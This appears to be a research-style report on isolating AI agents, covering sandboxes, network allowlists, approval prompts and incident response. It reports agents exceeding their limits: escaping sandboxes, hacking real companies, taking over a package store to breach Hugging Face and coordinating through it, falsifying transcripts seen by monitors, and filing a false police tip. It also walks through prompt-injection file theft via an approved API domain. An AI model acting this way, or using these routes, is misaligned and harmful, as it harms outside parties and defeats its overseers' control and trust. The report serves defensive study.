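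gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) goes through what this meant for a real flaw in Linux. The exploit relied on the loopback interface, the network connection a machine has to itself, and in gVisor that interface stays inside the sandbox. Even if the Sentry had had the same flaw, the attacker would have gained control of the Sentry only, with its few permitted calls to the host. Users pay for this in speed. Anthropic estimates that pure computation hardly slows down and simple system calls take about twice as long, while programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

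A virtual machine runs a complete second operating system, with its own kernel, on virtual hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. A microVM is a stripped-down version. Firecracker, for example, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, and it leaves out virtual devices that the agent doesn't need. A full virtual machine can run more kinds of software, but its extra devices give an attacker more code to attack, so a microVM may be more secure in that respect.

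Experts also disagree about whether virtual machines are safer than gVisor. NVIDIA's red team recommends full virtualisation and calls gVisor's guarantees "different and potentially weaker". gVisor's *Security Model* rejects the idea that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer by itself, because the code that emulates devices can be more complex than a system call and often runs without a sandbox of its own. gVisor's developers have an interest in defending their product, but Anthropic makes much the same point and rates both options "excellent (with correct setup)". An operator whose agent shares the host's kernel would probably gain more from moving to either option than from working out which is better.

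Programs in virtual machines or gVisor still share a processor, and some hardware flaws let one program infer another's data from how the processor behaves. Running the agent on a separate computer prevents this, but the agent may still be able to reach other systems over the network. gVisor's developers write that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture" and point out that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if a vulnerable service on the host is reachable from inside.

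The model itself may also try to escape the sandbox. Anthropic has seen its Claude models "helpfully" escape one to complete a task, with no attacker involved. It expects more capable models to make fewer obvious mistakes but to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. This makes strong isolation more valuable than it would be if only skilled human attackers looked for a way out.

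### Three designs at one company

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products. On claude.ai, its chat site, the agent runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a temporary file system for each session. A hijacked agent can do very little damage to the user's computer, but the agent also can't work in the user's own folders. The main danger is to Anthropic's servers and the other customers on them, so most of the security work before launch was traditional network security and authentication between services.

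Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, runs on the developer's own machine because a coding agent needs files and a command line to be of much use. Its process sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the current project, and blocks network access by default. Anthropic says the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the restrictions, so a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can still get a command to run without them. Anthropic relies on the typical user being a developer who can read and judge the command.

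Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't think its users should have to judge shell commands, so Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only a folder the user has chosen and a settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. In the original version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception.

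Under that design, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the fault. So Anthropic moved the agent's loop out to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. It also moved out the local MCP servers, small programs that connect the agent to other tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic now treats these like any other software a user might install, so the virtual machine doesn't protect against a malicious one.

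OpenAI uses a similar division for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version runs in a container that can use the network while it installs software but, by default, goes offline before the agent starts work. The system also removes any secrets it needed for the installation. The local version uses the operating system's restrictions to block network access by default and limit writing to the workspace.

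### The cost in visibility

Many companies run endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch processes and files for signs of an intrusion. When enterprise security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine's isolation confined the agent but also blocked the monitoring, so the whole virtual machine appeared on the host as one opaque process.

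Anthropic currently addresses this by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that moves an agent from a process sandbox to a virtual machine may therefore make an escape less likely but misuse inside the workspace harder to notice. It can recover some visibility by routing all network traffic through a proxy outside the virtual machine, which can log every connection, and by using gVisor's runtime monitoring, which can help detect a compromised program. Someone has to set these up and read the results, and Anthropic advises other builders to plan for this early.

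### What an intact boundary lets through

These technologies all place the same limits on an agent whether it is doing its job or following an attacker's instructions. gVisor's developers acknowledge that an attacker who takes over a program in the sandbox gets whatever access the operator gave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can use the files, credentials and network of the environment it runs in.

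Files in the workspace are the most obvious exposure, since a hijacked Cowork could damage anything in the folder its user chose. Anthropic offers a read-only mode and a mode that allows writing but not deleting. These limit the damage but don't prevent theft, because the agent has to read files to be useful. The folder may also contain files its owner has forgotten. Anthropic lists about ten kinds of file that often hold passwords or keys and warns operators to remove them before giving an agent even read-only access to a code directory.

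An agent can leak credentials even if it can't open a network connection. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) describes six months of red-team tests on agents, most of which people used through a chat service. When network limits blocked outbound connections, the testers could still often persuade the agent to reveal credentials in the conversation. The operator can't close that channel because users need to receive the agent's answers. It is safer to keep credentials out of the agent's reach and have a proxy outside the sandbox add them to outgoing requests.

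Network rules are usually coarse. A typical proxy checks the destination's name against an allowlist and doesn't look at the content, which is encrypted. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise a connection to a forbidden host as one to a permitted host. It also warns that an agent can send data to any destination on the list. Docker, which makes container software, gives the same warning about its microVM sandboxes and uses github.com as an example. Anyone can publish there, so an agent with access to the site can use it to pass data out. Some traffic may not reach the proxy at all. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that Cowork's web search and page-fetching tools bypass its network controls.

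Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, describe an agent sending data out of its sandbox without an attacker being involved. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a gVisor sandbox and asked it for a screenshot of a website. The chat interface couldn't display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link. This was harmless because the picture showed gVisor's public home page. If the picture had been a scan of somebody's passport, the same workaround would have been a data leak, and the sandbox would have allowed that too.

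### Files that left through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to a short list of domains. The list had to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't function without Anthropic's programming interface (API). The API also accepts file uploads, and it stores each file in the account whose API key (a secret string that identifies a customer) is sent with the request.

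*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrates how an attacker could steal files through an approved destination. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents, then adds a document from the internet that contains hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key. Claude follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate, which includes financial figures and parts of social security numbers, to the attacker's account. The proxy allows the request because its destination is approved, and no step requires human approval.

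PromptArmor published this demonstration two days after Cowork's release as a research preview. Willison (2026) called it "a creative workaround" in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (14 January). The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. A separate test with Opus 4.5, a more capable model that PromptArmor considered more resistant to injection, also leaked customer records through the same route. The more capable model therefore didn't prevent the leak, though two demonstrations can't show how much harder it made the attack.

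The weakness was already known from Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, which describes the same gap in the code-execution feature of Claude's chat product. The researcher Johann Rehberger reported the gap to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, it confirmed that such vulnerabilities were in scope and that it shouldn't have closed the report. Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

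Anthropic's eventual fix was a new proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session token the machine itself received. A request with an attacker's key fails, so an upload can go only to the user's own account. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from any other customer's. However, an attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine's operating system might be able to get around the proxy.

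Anthropic says it used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now thinks of it as a grant of capabilities. Each entry gives the agent every function it can reach at that address. Each of Hardy's capabilities covered a single object, but a domain name can cover hundreds of functions, and the site's owner can add more without telling the operator. An operator should therefore ask what a stranger could do with each entry, including entries for the product maker's own domains. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot coding agent, for example, always permits some hosts that Copilot uses to interact with GitHub.

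Some controls limit what an agent can do on a domain it is allowed to reach. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits an agent to the kinds of web request normally used for reading. This would block an ordinary file upload, but the agent could still leak data through the web addresses it requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a tighter control for code. When the agent saves its work to GitHub, a proxy checks that it is writing only to the branch the user configured, then adds the real credential. But somebody has to write and maintain a check like this for each service.

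Lists of permitted commands have the same weakness as lists of domains. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, told an audience that such lists had made some attacks easier because the agent already had approval to run the commands the attacker needed.

### An employee as the attacker's messenger

In February 2026 a member of Anthropic's red team emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like a list of setup steps, but one step told Claude to read the file that held the employee's cloud credentials, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

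All the runs used a single prompt that had already succeeded, so the 96% figure measures only how reliably that prompt worked once somebody had pasted it in. The model offered almost no protection in this case. The figure doesn't measure how many employees would have pasted the prompt in, so it isn't the success rate of phishing attempts.

Anthropic says its model-level defences failed because they look for departures from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. A network rule that blocked the outgoing request would have worked, and so would a file rule that kept the credentials out of reach, because neither depends on anyone's intentions.

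Claude Code's default sandbox rules, though, wouldn't necessarily have kept the agent from the credentials, because they let it read files. They deny network access, but according to Anthropic's description of the sandbox, its proxy prompts the user to confirm a new domain. An employee who has just agreed to run a colleague's setup steps might well confirm that too. To stop a deceived user reliably, the company has to set a limit that the user can't lift. For the most sensitive cases, NVIDIA recommends company-wide lists of forbidden destinations and files that no local approval can override.

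After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack chat, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### The email assistant in a perfect virtual machine

Suppose the email assistant's maker puts it in a virtual machine that nobody can break out of. The virtual machine holds a folder of the user's documents and can connect to one address, the user's mail provider. The maker can then claim that, whatever a stranger's email gets the model to do, the model can't install software on the user's laptop, read a file outside that folder or connect to a server the attacker controls. All three claims pass the compromised-model test.

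The tax-return attack still works if the tax return is in the folder, because the file can leave by email, which the maker intended to let through the boundary. The network rule doesn't stop it because the rule checks only the destination server, and the mail provider's server is the same whether the message is for a colleague or a thief. The recipient's address is inside the request, which the rule doesn't check.

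The approved-domain case has the same structure, but its fix is harder to apply to email. Cowork's uploads belonged in only one account, so Anthropic could write an exact rule, whereas email has many proper recipients, some of them new. An address-book rule in the harness would stop this theft but also stop the assistant from answering a new customer. The maker has to make that choice however strong the virtual machine is. The user can also keep the tax return out of the folder, which would protect it better than a stronger hypervisor could.

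The virtual machine may still be very worthwhile. Suppose that without it, ten hostile emails succeed each year. Nine steal a file, at a cost of $1,000 each, and one plants malicious software on the laptop, at a cost of $20,000, so the expected loss is $29,000 a year. A perfect virtual machine would stop only one of the ten attacks, the one that plants software, but would cut the expected loss by more than two-thirds, to $9,000. The user could cancel that gain by moving many more documents into the folder.

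### The case for isolation

Despite these cases, sandboxes do provide real protection. Across its three products, Anthropic found that the standard components (the hypervisors, gVisor and Linux's system-call filter) had been dependable, while the proxy it had built itself failed. It attributes the difference to the years of attacks that the standard components have been through. This is one company's account of its own products, and as Herley would point out, an absence of known escapes doesn't prove that none is possible. But there is more reason to trust software that skilled people have long tried to break than software nobody has attacked yet, and operators can act on this by building as few of their own components as possible.

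NVIDIA's January guidance treats three controls as mandatory for agents that run code:

- The sandbox blocks network access except to known destinations, so an attacker can't simply send data out or take remote control of the machine.
- It blocks writing outside the workspace. Some files elsewhere run automatically, for instance whenever the user opens a terminal, so an agent that can change them can get its code executed outside the sandbox later.
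- It blocks every change to the agent's own configuration files, even inside the workspace and even if the user approves. These files can contain commands that the harness runs outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA recommends blocking most other actions outside the workspace by default and letting the user approve individual cases. Each action would need a new approval, because an attacker could reuse permission that the user gave earlier for a legitimate edit to a startup file. Its other recommendations include using a separate kernel, blocking reads outside the workspace, and regularly deleting the whole environment so that old secrets don't accumulate.

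The guidance excludes risks from inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA considers the user's responsibility. That is a reasonable limit for advice on sandboxing, but it leaves out much of what could go wrong with an email assistant, whose output is largely mail to other people. NVIDIA also writes that blocking network access to arbitrary sites prevents data theft unless the attacker has an additional exploit. The approved-domain attack, which became public the same month, used an allowed site and needed no exploit against the virtual machine.

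People who attack agents for a living tend to value isolation more than other defences. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger, who had reported the gap in Claude's allowlist, argued in September 2026 that operating-system isolation and network control are the real boundary. He advised, "Do not trust the model output". Although Perot and Chen have an interest in promoting gVisor, they describe it as "necessary, but not sufficient" for agents. They recommend keeping credentials and the component that decides on permissions outside the sandbox, where a hijacked agent can't change them.

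Tight network limits slowed NVIDIA's red team and made its attacks less reliable, according to the company's July report. Where operators enforced these limits, the testers had to do everything by talking to the agent instead of connecting to its machine, so they had to get around output filters and restart sessions after the agent began refusing. NVIDIA gives no figures for the effect, so its size is unclear. The company also lists missing network controls among the four weaknesses its testers typically found in the agents they managed to exploit.

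## Why do boundaries that operators rely on turn out to be missing?

A sandbox can let data out while working as its maker intended. Operators can also rely on a boundary that doesn't exist, because they misunderstood what a component does, never tested a setting, or assumed that someone else had tested it. Until something goes wrong, they feel as safe as operators whose boundaries work, and they probably give their agents as much freedom.

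### A separate account on a Mac mini

McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer* describes how its writer spent a weekend installing OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Perot and Chen ran in gVisor, on a dedicated Mac mini. He gave the agent a separate account without administrator rights. He reasoned that a bad instruction to the agent could harm only a machine that held none of his personal files.

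He then ran OpenClaw's built-in security audit, which found one problem, a firewall he hadn't turned on. Finally, he switched to the agent's account and was able to list the files in his own home folder. The agent could read his documents, downloads and files in OneDrive, a cloud storage service, but it couldn't change them.

He had been wrong to think the computer held no personal files, because he had put some there under his own account. He had also been wrong to think the second account kept the agent away from his files. The audit could not have revealed either mistake, because it checks OpenClaw's configuration and not what the operating system allows.

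He still isn't sure why the files were readable. Recent versions of macOS usually lock the standard folders, but other users may be able to list the home folder itself, and cloud storage folders don't always get the same protection. He made his home folder private with a single command, and he advises readers to confirm the fix by trying again from the agent's account.

The gap lasted throughout setup and testing, and nothing bad happened. One person's experience with one machine can't show how common the problem is. But he had followed the usual advice to create a separate account, and he found the gap only by trying something the agent should have been blocked from doing.

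### A trust prompt that came too late

When developers open a project in Claude Code, it asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities that let something in the folder take effect before the user had agreed to anything. Developers could reasonably have believed that the prompt prevented this.

In the most direct case, a developer downloads somebody else's project to review a proposed change. The project contains a settings file that can make Claude Code run a command automatically. Claude Code read this file at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the project, so an attacker's command would already have run by the time the developer could answer "no". The other two cases had a similar structure. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs the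 project's configuration. Anthropic says when the reports arrived, but not how long each flaw had existed.

Checks can also come too early. An approved folder may contain a shortcut to a file somewhere else. If the harness checks the shortcut's location before following it, it will open a file outside the approved folder. Anthropic warns about this in connection with Cowork, and also warns that suppliers can change remote tools after the user has approved them.

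The email assistant could easily have the same fault. Suppose it asks, "Do you want me to open this message from a new sender?" and includes a one-line summary to help the user decide. To write the summary, the model must already have read the message, including any instructions in it.

### Test machines that were supposed to be offline

AI laboratories test how well their models can hack so that they know which safeguards to add before release. In a common test, called capture the flag, the model must break into another machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of this kind that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.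 Neither company knew about the connection.

Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It groups them into three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
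- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The false statement about internet access made these attacks more likely, because the models mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 realised this in all four runs and continued. Anthropic cautions against concluding much about the models from three uncontrolled incidents, which it regards mainly as an operational failure.

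The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do unaided. Anthropic says this is safe only when the test environment is properly contained, and that its usual safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Leaving them off seemed safe because Anthropic mistakenly believed the network boundary was in place, so the tests ran without either protection.

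Anthropic began looking on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a serious incident of its own. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, another laboratory, Irregular, also mistakenly gave internet access to OpenAI models it was testing, and one of them operated a real website using credentials it had found.

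### A package store that led outside

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review involved a more elaborate boundary. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in containers with no direct internet access. The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package store it hosted itself. OpenAI expected this to give the agents the packages they needed without letting them reach the internet.

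But the store, Artifactory, could fetch material from outside, and many agents used it with the same credential. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. METR says the agents were meant to be fully isolated from one another, but they found they could leave messages in the store, at first without exploiting any vulnerability. To reach the internet, they had to exploit flaws in the store's software. So the boundary between the agents was missing, and the one around them depended on a single complicated program having no serious flaws.

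OpenAI's report shows how many chances it had to discover this:

- **8 May:** An agent in a training run can't finish its task without the internet. It tries to get out through the store and fails.
- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet through the store. At around the same time, an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop.
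- **5 July:** After the store crashes, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of it. They take it offline and begin closing the routes they know about.
- **7 July:** The tests resume.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again, and over the following days they use a different flaw in the store.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
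- **20 July:** OpenAI connects an alert from the previous day with the break-in, which Hugging Face had already disclosed.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are approximate because METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the week of the attack, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

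Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that when it repaired the store, its incident response leaders didn't understand why the message board mattered. Yet an OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access six weeks before the tests resumed.

A boundary that holds while agents have work they can do may fail once they get stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board.

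### How long the gaps lasted

In a later case that involved no hacking, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police during an automated test on randomly selected websites. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police website's spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

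| Case | Harm began | Operator found it | Delay | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | 27 July, though Anthropic could reach only two of three |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 7 October |

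Anthropic's figure is a range because the company dated the earliest incident only to April. Members of Congress put the delay at roughly three months in a letter to the company, published by the Office of Rep. Casar. OpenAI's nine days look short partly because they are counted from the break-in. Its agents had first reached the internet through the store 55 days before OpenAI made the connection.

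Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, gives detection delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months. He co-founded the security company Mitiga, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the 72-day figure exactly matches the dates from the Philadelphia police. The other two are close to the ends of the range for Anthropic's April incident, though Anthropic's report isn't precise enough to confirm either.

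His counts are harder to check. He says roughly 30 incidents have been disclosed and puts his own tally at more than 80, but such totals depend heavily on what counts as one incident. Anthropic counts six runs as three incidents, while 700 agents attacking Hugging Face usually count as one. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 test runs, with 19 separate actions, which could add one, 10 or 19 to the total. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its case involved no missing network boundary.

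### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the US national standards institute (NIST), the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. It calls such agents "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. The tax-return theft wouldn't qualify, because an attacker instructed the assistant. Much of the advice still applies, though, because a missing boundary can allow both kinds of harm.

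The agencies want operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Operators should test their controls with both human testers and AI systems before relying on them. They should also limit communication between agents to the intended channels, which OpenAI's shared package store didn't do. Even a very simple test would have shown that Anthropic's supposedly offline machines had an open route to the internet.

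One of the later practices that National Law Review summarises is to deploy canaries, which are decoys or alarms that an agent should never touch in normal work. The maker of the email assistant could add a fake password file that no genuine request needs, and have the harness stop the assistant if it opens the file. A canary can reveal a failed boundary only if the agent happens to touch it, so an untouched canary doesn't show that the boundary is sound.

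Operators should also test their monitors. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its graders or monitors. The two findings may concern different logs, but an operator who hasn't tested the monitors has no good way to tell whether they show what the agents really did.

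After an incident, operators should rebuild from versions they have verified and check that the monitoring, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart anything. They should also confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A replay can confirm that the old flaw is fixed, but it reveals little about the rest of the boundary. After OpenAI's restart on 7 July, a replay of the June attack would probably have failed against the repaired store, which would have been reassuring, but agents were soon using another flaw.

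### The people outside

Parnes objects that the practices leave the victims exposed. The agencies do write mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents harmed companies that had no part in the tests and couldn't inspect the boundaries. Three of the ten practices concern reporting, though. Under these, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them.

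Notification helps only after the developer has noticed something. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days, and Anthropic itself had not known about it for the first 72. A duty to report immediately would have saved only the last nine. Outsiders therefore depend more on the developer's monitoring than on its willingness to report, and until they are notified they have only their own defences. The spam filter in Philadelphia worked, but the companies that Anthropic's models attacked had weaknesses, such as poor passwords, that any human attacker could also have used.

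Eurasia Review instead criticizes the lack of a common international record of failures and near misses. The events of July suggest that such a record would help. Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed since April, but Anthropic found them within three days of OpenAI disclosing its own. If OpenAI had shared the warning signs it saw in May and June, other laboratories might have checked their machines sooner.

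The practices are voluntary, but they will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, according to National Law Review. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is planning further guidance after a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and partners.

### Which causes a design could remove

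A check that comes too late is the easiest cause to remove. The maker changes the order of operations once, as in Claude Code's fix, and everyone who installs the update benefits without having to learn anything or watch more closely.

Designers can also have the harness test many settings that would otherwise go untested. Each time it starts, the harness could attempt a few forbidden actions, such as contacting an outside server or reading another user's files, and stop if any succeeds. This would have caught the open folder on the Mac mini and the open connection on Anthropic's test machines. The harness has to repeat the attempts because, as OpenAI notes, several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap later. These tests would not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store, since nobody knew what to try.

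Divided responsibility is harder to fix in software. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the connection, and each might reasonably have thought that the other had. A startup test would help here too, because whoever launches the agent wouldn't need to rely on a partner's assurance. It wouldn't have helped OpenAI's on-call staff, who had an alert and needed a clear rule about when to stop a run. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is close to what CISA and its partners ask of manufacturers. If Anthropic and Irregular both did this, they would duplicate some work, but that seems worthwhile to make sure somebody has checked the boundary.

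A simpler design depends on fewer assumptions that could be wrong, though no design can remove them all. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the vendor LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to the package store, a caching proxy, was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI provided the store because some tasks require packages, and fetching them internally seemed safer than contacting public sites. It could have installed the packages first and then cut the connection, as the cloud version of Codex does by default, but an agent that needed another package halfway through a task would have had to do without it. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the store from this research environment.

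The email assistant's address-book rule also depends on the user having chosen everyone in the address book. Suppose the mail provider automatically adds everyone the user replies to, and the harness lets the assistant answer new customers after a quick confirmation. A stranger sends a harmless question, the user approves a reply, and the provider adds the stranger to the address book. The stranger can then ask for the tax return. The harness would enforce its rule correctly throughout. The maker could prevent the theft by counting only addresses that the user had added by hand.

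## How much do approval prompts and injection filters add?

In the address-book example, the stranger succeeded because the user approved a reply that looked harmless. Many agents depend on approvals like this, or on models that check incoming text and proposed actions for signs of an attack. A harness can guarantee that no email leaves without a click, even if an attacker controls the model, but the user may click without reading the email. Filters may also fail to recognise an attack. The value of approvals and filters therefore depends on how many harmful actions they stop in practice.

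### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and showed signs of approval fatigue within weeks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% and suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

Users may well approve requests without reading them, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and five of the requests are harmful. A careful user who rejects only those five approves 99.5% of the requests, just half a percentage point less than a user who approves everything without reading.

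To tell these users apart, an operator needs to know what share of the *harmful* requests they reject. Ordinary logs don't show this because nobody has labelled the requests as harmful or harmless. The operator could plant some harmful requests and count the rejections, then check whether users reject fewer of them as the prompts accumulate. Measuring how long users spend on each prompt would also help.

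Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully. But a plan can be unsatisfactory for many reasons unrelated to danger, so users would probably reject plans more often even if they read both equally carefully.

Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow nearly anything. For example, an agent allowed to run any Python program can do whatever a Python program can do. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether.

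Experienced users turn prompts off more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same Anthropic study, puts this share above 40% among the most experienced users. Their rate of interrupting the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This can work for code, which a developer can usually restore, but it works less well for an email assistant, because a bad email has already been sent by the time the user notices it.

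### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic has also tested whether people reject dangerous commands, which an approval rate alone can't measure. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

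Testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated approver, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people get used to warnings and stop reading them. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in some other way.

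Fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes", or not understood the commands. They may also not have cared much, because the test environment contained none of their own files, so people protecting their own work might catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells the automated approver that did better.

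If the number of prompts does cause the decline, asking less often should help. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84%, which would reduce a session's 50 prompts to eight. At the study's rates, that would raise the share of dangerous commands caught from about 5% to about 17%, but most would still get through.

Using both the testers and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, for a total of 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. A person might pay more attention if they saw only the few actions that a classifier flagged as doubtful, but the study didn't test this.

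If the email assistant's confirmation dialog were as effective as these testers, it would reduce ten successful attacks a year to 8.6. But if the operator feels reassured and gives the assistant access that makes each incident 16% more expensive, the expected loss returns to about its original level.

### What the approver can't see

Even an attentive approver may lack the information to decide. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make", which follows instructions in a project file called a Makefile. The approval prompt is the same whether those instructions delete only the build files or delete the source code and its history.

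Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A model that read only the conversation and the command couldn't reliably tell the dangerous tasks from the harmless ones. It let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

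The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command with the network off, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. An approver model reads a short report of these effects, and Caper then keeps the result or restores the snapshot. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. When the approver instead read a model's prediction of the effects, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the twins. Running the command therefore helped mainly by allowing more harmless work.

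Neither benchmark that Wu and colleagues used includes an attacker who knows about Caper. Such an attacker could write a tool that detects the trial run and does nothing harmful until it ends. A trial run also can't undo anything that leaves the machine, so it can't include sending an email.

An email is easier to judge from an approval prompt than a shell command is. The prompt can show the full address, the text and the names of the attachments, which is most of what the user needs to know. If it shows only "Reply to Maria about the invoice?", the user lacks the information to judge the request, like the developer who can't see the Makefile.

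### Tools that change after approval

Users often approve a tool once and then let the agent use it indefinitely. If the tool is a program installed on their own machine, they can inspect the code and pin the version. The operator of a remote tool can change it at any time, so the agent may be using a different version from the one the user approved.

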